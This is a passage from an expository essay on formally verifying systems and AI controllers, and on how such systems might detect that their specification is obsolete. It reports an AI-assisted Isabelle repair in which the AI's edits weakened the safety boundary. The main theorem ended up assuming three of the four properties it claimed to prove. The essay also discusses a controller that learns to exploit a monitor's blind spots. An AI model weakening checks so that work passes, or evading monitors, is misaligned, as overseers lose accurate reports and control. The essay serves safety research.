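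The seL4 proof grew from 200,000 lines to about 500,000 in 2015, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, and to a million by 2021. Klein and Kolanski (2021) explain how the team keeps it maintainable in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*. The security proofs rest on an abstract description of the kernel, so optimising the C code usually doesn't affect them. Engineers have separated some processor-specific proofs from the general ones. A server rechecks the proofs when someone changes the code and records which proof version matches each kernel version.

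These measures need foresight, and Klein and Kolanski warn that a change which breaks an abstraction can require a lot of work. They conclude that high assurance is "still not cheap" but is commercially viable and can be maintained continuously. The changes they describe are mostly new features, processors and optimisations, so seL4 shows how much work it takes to prove something again, but not how often changes in the outside world make that necessary.

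The proof-repair tool Pumpkin Pi can adapt earlier proofs when a programmer replaces one representation of data with an equivalent one. Repair is harder when an assumption about the controlled system becomes false, because the changed system is not equivalent to the old one and the old theorem may no longer be true.

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a repair of this harder kind. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims memory other programs have stopped using. Its original proof did not cover data that a program can modify after creating it. Such changes can make an old object point to a younger one, violating a property the proof relied on. The developers added code to track these pointers and repaired the proofs with OpenAI's Codex, under human supervision. They warn that a proof can pass every check and still "certify the wrong property"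 if a theorem has been weakened or an inappropriate precondition added.

### The double tank

Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) document this in their own work in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*. They were verifying a controller for two water tanks. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and the controller reads the levels at regular intervals and sets the pump. They wanted to prove that neither tank overflows, that the lower tank settles at a new target level in time and stays there, and that the system behaves acceptably for long enough overall.

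They began with nine Isabelle files containing the definitions, the main theorems and ten unfinished proofs. They asked ChatGPT for proofs, ran each suggestion through Isabelle, and used the error messages in the next attempt. Of the 59 distinct versions they kept, 23 worked. By the end they had sixteen files, about 6,250 lines, with no gaps that Isabelle could detect.

Then they compared the result with the original outline. Of the outline's 100 named definitions and theorems, 16 had changed in content. Some changes were necessary, such as defining terms that the outline had left undefined, but others altered what the proof was about.

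Six of the sixteen concerned the safety boundary. The original required each level to be *less than* the tank's capacity, but the revised version required it to be *at most* the capacity. The revised version therefore counted a full tank as safe, leaving no margin for a disturbance or a sensor error. The monitor had changed in the same way, so it would also have reported a full tank as safe.

The main theorem had changed even more. With the technical conditions left out, the two versions were:

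- original: the controller ensures safety, settling, stability and availability
- revised: if settling, stability and availability hold, then safety, settling, stability and availability hold

The revised theorem is true, but it proves only safety and assumes the other three requirements. It was still called an end-to-end assurance result, so anyone who read only its name would think all four had been proved. A search for contradictory premises would not have revealed the problem, because the three assumed requirements can all be true together. Each edit had looked reasonable, and Isabelle correctly accepted them all.

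Woodcock and colleagues rebuilt the proof with a repair tool called CAPRI. For each task, engineers write a contract that lists which parts of the files may change. CAPRI accepts a repair only if Isabelle accepts the proof and a separate checker finds no changes outside the permitted parts. In a trial, they replaced a theorem with a trivial one, which Isabelle accepted but CAPRI rejected.

Woodcock and colleagues still used the original nine files to decide what to prove, and took useful intermediate results from the larger version. By 31 July 2026 all ten proofs were complete, and the main theorem no longer listed the three requirements as premises. It now derives all four from conditions on the system's behaviour over time. These conditions already include strict safety and close tracking of the target, so most of the work is showing that the modelled tanks and controller satisfy them.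 Woodcock and colleagues have not yet proved this, but they have named the missing theorem and stated it exactly, which makes the gap much harder to overlook.

This is one small project, and its developers judged for themselves which changes mattered. The checker is also unverified, and because it compares text, it cannot assess whether a change the contract permits is good. Still, the case is strong evidence that engineers should review theorem statements separately from their proofs, especially when the same tool can edit both.

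### What AI-written proofs change

AI has made writing proofs much cheaper. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI agent turned a human-written proof into 1,938 lines of Isabelle for $139 in computing charges, or about 7 cents a line. A person had to intervene in the proof engineering only once, when the agent misread the software's responses. At ten times that price, the 200,000 lines of the first seL4 proof would cost about $140,000, far less than 20 years of specialist salaries. The comparison favors the AI because it started from a finished argument, while the seL4 team had to work out their own.

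Proofs about large software systems depend on thousands of earlier definitions and results. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that two language models failed to prove a representative seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of error messages. Models have improved much since then, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models. Researchers are also building specialised tools. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) presents one that writes complete Isabelle proofs for seL4 theorems and explains each step in English, partly to reduce the effort of maintaining the proofs as the kernel changes.

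People still had to check what had been proved. The agent in *Just Type It in Isabelle!* also formalised an AI-written proof at almost the same computing cost, but it needed more human feedback because the formal version did not always match the intended argument. Isabelle cannot detect such a mismatch because it checks only the formal version.

Making proofs easier to produce helps most when engineers already know what has changed. An AI could prove in moments that the crossing is safe for 50 m/s trains with a detector at 1,500 m, and a railway that could do this for every crossing would have less reason to delay revisions. But the new proof would use the same 15 s for the slowest vehicle, because that figure comes from a roadside survey. The proof would pass every check even if lorries now need 19 s, in which case the crossing might not be clear until 31 s, one second after the train can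 arrive.

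## Can a verified AI controller tell that its specification is obsolete?

A crossing controller with a camera could time the lorries itself, find that they now need 19 s instead of 15, and so detect that one line of its environment model is out of date. It is much less clear that a controller could do this for everything its proof relies on, especially if part of the controller is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules.

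### What engineers can prove about learned controllers

Much of the research concerns aircraft. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, chooses turns from a table that took up more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers compressed an early version into 45 small neural networks, which need less than 3 megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, each about what a network advises across a range of positions and speeds.

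Such a proof relates a network's inputs to its outputs but does not show whether the aircraft will collide. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) checked for collisions directly. Even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice immediately and an intruder that flies straight, they found cases in which the networks' advice led to a collision.

Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer (2024) had more success with networks that give vertical advice. Their method has four steps:

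1. Take the safe regions from a proof in KeYmaera X, like the one for the ACAS X table.
2. Turn them into a condition on the network, which is that in every state it must choose advice that the proof allows there.
3. Check this condition over all the states with a tool for verifying neural networks.
4. Conclude that a network meeting the condition is as safe as the original proof says, for an unlimited time.

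The method proved the networks safe in some scenarios and located the regions of unsafe advice in others. These safety proofs rely on the original proof's environment model, so agile drones could make their assumptions false too.

These networks are tiny by current standards. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that verifying large models directly runs into severe scaling problems. They would keep such models away from direct control and prove properties of the smaller components around them.

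Neural-network controllers for power grids are harder still to verify. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a research programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann writes that finding a direct proof that such a network keeps a grid stable may be intractable. He instead proposes training a second network as a certificate, a function whose value falls as the system moves towards safety. Finding a suitable function is difficult, but a small trusted program can check one against a model of the grid, though not against the grid itself, with little computation.

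### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of assurance to much more capable systems. A *world model*, their term for an environment model, describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

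The proposal allows each part to be more or less rigorous. The weakest option for the world model is to have none, which leaves the assumptions implicit in the training data. Stronger options include models that human experts have fully audited and, more ambitiously, models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, overestimating where it cannot be exact.

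Dalrymple and colleagues expect conditions to shift after deployment, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. For example, people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once those cars are familiar, and earlier safety records would then no longer apply. They propose watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disabling the AI if any appear. Since nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, a trustworthy backup must bring the system to a safe state. Operators can also approve the AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier passes it again.

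A footnote in the paper shows why the period matters. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a controller acts once a second and ε is one in ten million. The probability that the guarantee holds is at least 99.1% over a day, but this lower bound falls to about 4% over a year. Short approvals therefore help, provided that each renewal includes a fresh check of the world model. If a verifier reran the crossing's proof every night against the same file, it would keep renewing the approval no matter how fast the trains had become.

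### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that produced the first draft of the proposal and became one of its sharpest critics. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that some of the suggested proofs about biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The wider complaint is that nobody can build a world model that is both sound and precise enough to be useful.

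Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove a system safe. The crossing's speed assumption is a similar bound, and engineers could make it more cautious. If they allowed for trains at 60 m/s and moved the detector out to 1,800 m, the fastest train would still take 30 s to reach the crossing, but the barriers would be down for three minutes before a slow goods train arrived. This protects against change in a quantity that the model contains, but it would not have covered the light railcar.

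Ammann suggests that DNA synthesis machines refuse to make any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell, even though this would also block some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, would have the machines make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. It is much easier to prove that the machines follow this rule, but the board has to keep the list up to date, and the proof would not show whether the list is current.

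Hatfield-Dodds also wrote, in a comment on Ammann's reply, that monitoring is worth planning, but that anyone who really had a guarantee wouldn't need it. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a proof of A → G guarantees G only while A holds, so checking A is worthwhile. The objection has more force against the name "guaranteed safe", which suggests that A already holds.

Another complaint is that advocates describe well-understood, closed settings when arguing that the method is feasible, but general-purpose AI when arguing that it is needed. Ammann accepts much of this, replying that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and that electricity grids and supply chains are better candidates. Grids are a mixed example because their physics is well understood, but the Blue Cut fire showed that inverters could miscalculate the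 grid's frequency, which a model built around spinning generators would have left out.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs at least makes those beliefs explicit. Explicit beliefs help an auditor, but they help a running controller less, because it also needs a way to detect when one of them has become false.

### ARIA's change of course

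ARIA set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to test these ideas in practice. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI, including in safety-critical sectors. The programme has since largely moved away from physical systems.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a phase of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have developed specialised AI models. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had concluded that general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the necessary abilities, according to an interview published by ARIA (2025). The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page,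 *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight new cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser.

Another hope in the original plan was for agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely. The 2026 plan still describes certifying a main controller, monitor and backup as one system, and checking incoming observations against the environment model. Under this plan, verified products should also survive changes in the real world.

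The first-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists an active theory project, led by Mirco Giacobbe, on supermartingale certificates. Earlier work by Giacobbe and others showed how to monitor these certificates. But the programme ends in late 2027, and most of its new demonstrations will concern code and computer hardware, so they are unlikely to show how a verified controller handles a grid that changes over twenty years.

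### The argument for self-detection

Suppose that engineers nevertheless build such a system for a grid or an aircraft, with a learned controller, a monitor and a backup. The claim that it can detect its own obsolescence in time to keep people safe needs five premises:

1. The engineers have written down every assumption that the proof relies on.
2. The monitor can observe whether each assumption holds.
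3. The monitor's own model stays valid.
4. There is a safe fallback.
5. The alarm leads someone with authority to act.

Learned components make the first premise harder to satisfy, because some assumptions exist only as patterns in the training data. If every training image showed a dry road, a network may depend on dry roads even though nobody decided that it should. The 2025 survey of published assumptions found few about neural networks.

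The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for a partial substitute in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. An applicant has to define the conditions in which the system will operate, then monitor whether each input stays within its expected range and whether the inputs follow the expected distribution. The second check is needed because values that are each within range can form an unfamiliar combination. For example, if a camera system is trained on bright summer days and dark winter ones, its training data cover the full range of light and temperature but may not include a dark, hot afternoon before a thunderstorm.

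The best way to defend the first premise is to weaken it. A monitor can catch a change that nobody listed if the change affects something it measures. For example, a camera timing vehicles at the crossing would have caught the queue caused by the new traffic signal. Engineers then need a complete list only of the quantities the proof uses, which is much shorter than a list of everything that might disturb them. This does not help when the meaning of a term has changed, because a railcar that the sensors never detect as a train does not appear in the measurements.

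The second premise fails for some assumptions, however good the controller is. For example, an aircraft cannot discover an error in its own altimeter, so ground stations measure its height. A changed requirement is even harder to detect. When a regulator decides that a crossing must be empty for 10 s instead of 3, nothing changes on the railway that a sensor could detect.

Ground stations and regulators could send the controller information that it doesn't observe itself. This would make the system safer, but the controller would then be relying on them to detect that its specification is obsolete and tell it so.

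Learned perception adds another problem if the monitor and the controller get their data from the same network. If that network mistakes a new kind of vehicle for an empty road, both receive the same error. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report "unknown" when their confidence is low, and to give the evidence for each classification. This works only if confidence is low when the network is likely to be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine-learning methods give wrong answers with high confidence in new situations. A second sensor of a different type, such as radar, is better protection.

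### Who monitors the monitor?

A monitor has thresholds, sensors and usually a model, and all of these can become outdated. The test desk at Waterloo, for example, was a checking device whose design no longer matched the railway after it changed. Adding a second monitor to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second has assumptions that can become outdated too.

The strongest reply is that each layer of monitoring can assume less than the one below it. For instance, a betting monitor can test a model's predictions without knowing why they might fail. The layers can also end at a monitor that people recalibrate on a fixed schedule, as the agencies that measure aircraft height do.

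How much protection an extra layer adds depends on whether it fails independently of the others. Suppose two monitors each miss one change in ten. If their misses are independent, both miss about one change in a hundred, but if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared flaw, both miss about one in twenty. The world model is an obvious possible source of such a flaw. ARIA plans to certify the controller, monitor and backup together, which would show that they work together in that model, but if the model is wrong, all three could be wrong at once.

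### A backup that relies on the same model

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, points out that no single response is always safe. Stopping, for example, can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load. The survey suggests that the system move to whichever state is least risky in its current task.

Ammann's reply to critics describes a design called black-box Simplex that makes this easier to prove. Before each step, software checks whether the backup could still recover if the learned controller kept control a little longer. If it could not, the backup takes over at once. Engineers then need to prove only that the system stays within reach of a safe backup, without having to prove that the learned controller is safe.

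But they have to calculate that reach from a model. A car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. On ice that halves its braking, it needs 50 m. If the software relies on the model and hands over control 30 m before an obstacle, the car will hit the obstacle when the road is icy.

Dalrymple and colleagues would give the backup its own world model with weaker assumptions. If that model assumed braking of only 4 m/s², the software would always hand over at least 50 m away. It would do so even on dry roads, making the car slower and more hesitant every day to protect it on a few days. That trade-off is often reasonable, but it protects only against changes that the weaker model allows. The backup may also have to run for a long time. A car's backup can bring it to the roadside in a minute, but a grid might need its backup for months while engineers revise the specification.

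### Authority to declare a specification obsolete

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* observes that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to use it. When a specification is obsolete, authority is often the hardest of these to provide. The operator on duty may be allowed to switch off the controller, but other people usually hold the authority to declare its specification obsolete and approve a new one. The cause may also be something that only another organisation controls. For example, the FAA could restrict aircraft with vulnerable altimeters but had no power over the transmitters.

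An airworthiness directive is the nearest thing aviation has to a formal declaration that a specification is obsolete because, unlike an alarm on a screen, it binds every owner of an aircraft of that design. Spain did not pass its revised voltage rules until after the blackout, which shows what can happen when a decision is delayed.

The people best placed to declare a specification obsolete may also have reasons to delay. A company loses money when it stops a controller, and if nothing goes wrong afterwards, nobody can easily tell whether stopping it prevented an accident. Approvals that expire reverse this incentive, because the controller loses its permission to operate unless somebody signs a renewal. They suit a delivery robot better than a power grid, where a lapse might cause a blackout.

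Safety cases can make responsibility clearer if people keep them up to date. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which people revise throughout a system's life using operational data. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to general-purpose AI in "Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI" (2024). Their system links claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with set thresholds. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is no longer supported, and software helps people find and revise the affected parts of the argument.

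At the crossing, the indicator for the claim that every vehicle clears within 15 s could be the month's slowest clearing time. A reading of 17 s would then point directly to the claim it contradicts, and the railway could decide in advance who must respond and by when. Similarly, applicants following EASA's guidance have to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for in-service data, so that they can check whether their design assumptions still hold.

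Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on an argument about whether an AI model could help with serious cyberattacks. Such an argument can become outdated within months, because people find new ways to use the model even when it has not changed. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original argument must still be correct, especially when the possible harm is severe. An indicator can be attached only to a claim that somebody has made, so a dynamic safety case supports the fifth premise much better than the first.

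### When learning hides the change

A controller that learns while it operates can compensate for a change so well that nobody notices the change. Suppose a pump drains a tank that normally receives 0.5 litres of water per second, and up to 0.8 in a storm. The pump can remove 1 litre per second when new, and the proof assumes that it can always remove at least 0.8. As the pump wears out, the controller raises the pump's power to hold the water at the target level.

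| Pump capacity (litres per second) | Power needed in normal weather | Water level in normal weather | What happens in a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | On target | The pump copes |
| 0.8 | 63% | On target | The pump just copes |
| 0.6 | 83% | On target | The tank gains 0.2 litres per second |
| 0.5 | 100% | On target | The tank gains 0.3 litres per second |

A crude controller that always ran the pump at 50% would have let the water rise as soon as the pump began to wear, and someone would have investigated. The better controller compensates for the wear and keeps the water at the right level, so nobody notices the problem until a storm brings more water than the worn pump can handle.

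Autopilots that don't learn can also have this effect. In January 1997, ice built up on a Comair turboprop near Detroit while its autopilot was flying. The autopilot held course against the growing disturbance until the aircraft went out of control, and all 29 people on board died. American investigators concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the change in the controls and acted on it.

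Learning makes the change harder to detect because the controller also updates its predictions. Once it has adapted to the weak pump, its predictions match the water's behavior, and a monitor that uses the updated model finds nothing wrong. Engineers can avoid this by keeping a fixed copy of the model used in the proof and comparing new observations with it.

What the controller learns can also be evidence that its specification is obsolete. If it stores an explicit estimate of the pump's capacity, a monitor can raise an alarm when the estimate falls below 0.8. This is much harder with a large neural network, in which thousands of weights may have changed and none of them represents the pump.

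The other difficulty is that the controller's actions determine what the monitor sees. If nothing measures the inflow, 83% power might mean a worn pump in normal weather or a healthy pump in heavy rain. Holding the level steady produces the same data in both cases. A brief test at full power tells them apart. If u is the share of full power that holds the level steady, and r is how fast the tank empties at full power, the pump's capacity is

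c = r / (1 − u)

With u at 5/6, a worn pump empties the tank at 0.1 litres per second, which implies a capacity of 0.6. A healthy pump empties it at about 0.17 litres per second, which implies a capacity of 1.0. A controller that aimed only to keep the level steady would have no reason to run this test, so engineers have to require it. On a grid or an aircraft, an informative test may be too dangerous to run.

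A learning controller may also avoid the conditions that would show its model is wrong. In the wind example, the quickest monitor needed about 91 moves to the right. Suppose the wind blows in only one of two corridors and the robot has learned to prefer the other. If only one in a hundred of its moves is in the windy corridor, it needs about 9,100 moves to collect the same evidence.

Training can make this worse if it penalises alarms. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A controller rewarded for avoiding alarms might learn to run the system safely, or it might learn which situations the monitor cannot assess. Engineers should therefore keep the alarm out of the training reward and test the monitor on faults the controller has never encountered.

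### Stop, adapt or propose

People disagree about what a controller should do once it has evidence that its model is wrong. Some argue that it should stop and hand over control, because nobody knows whether it is safe outside the proof's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this as the default, with a backup for systems that cannot simply stop. Aviation regulators are also cautious about letting systems learn in service instead. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models whose training ends before approval. The FAA's AI roadmap from the same year separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" ones, which keep changing, and starts with the learned ones.

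A fixed model cannot mask drift by adapting to it, and it is clear which version the regulator approved. Handing over control is risky because the person or program that receives it may not cope. A pilot who rarely flies by hand, for example, may get the aircraft back when it is hardest to fly.

Engineers who prefer adaptation point out that the world always differs slightly from the model, so a system that stopped at every difference would hardly run. They would prove the controller safe for a range of conditions and let it adjust freely within that range. The US regulator, the FDA, has a comparable arrangement for AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing which changes it will make and how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

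This works well for changes that somebody foresaw. In the tank, the controller could adapt to any pump capacity between 0.8 and 1 litre per second, and the proof would still hold. But unless the controller also reported the capacity, nobody would see it using up the margin. The limit on pump capacity also doesn't account for a blocked outlet.

Supporters of the third policy see human effort as the bottleneck and would let an AI draft the new specification. Ammann envisages a small team of people directing many AI agents, with tools that show the team hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proof work, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine carefully. Zheng and colleagues want specifications to be versioned documents that change as evidence arrives from operation. In their scheme,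 an AI may propose a specification but is not trusted to judge whether it is right.

The worn pump shows why that restriction matters. With the pump's capacity at 0.6 litres per second, an AI could restore the proof by asking for a new pump or by lowering the assumed storm from 0.8 litres per second to 0.6. The second change requires no new equipment and gives an equally valid proof, and months of dry weather might seem to support it. An approver who sees only the finished proof cannot tell a good revision from a dangerous one, and a busy approver may stop checking revisions after the first fifty.

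The policies can be combined despite the disagreement, because they suit different stages of the problem. The controller can safely adapt while the pump's capacity is above 0.8, as long as it reports that capacity. Below 0.8, a second pump should take over while engineers decide what to do. An AI can draft the new specification in the meantime, but someone who has looked at the rainfall records must approve the storm figure.
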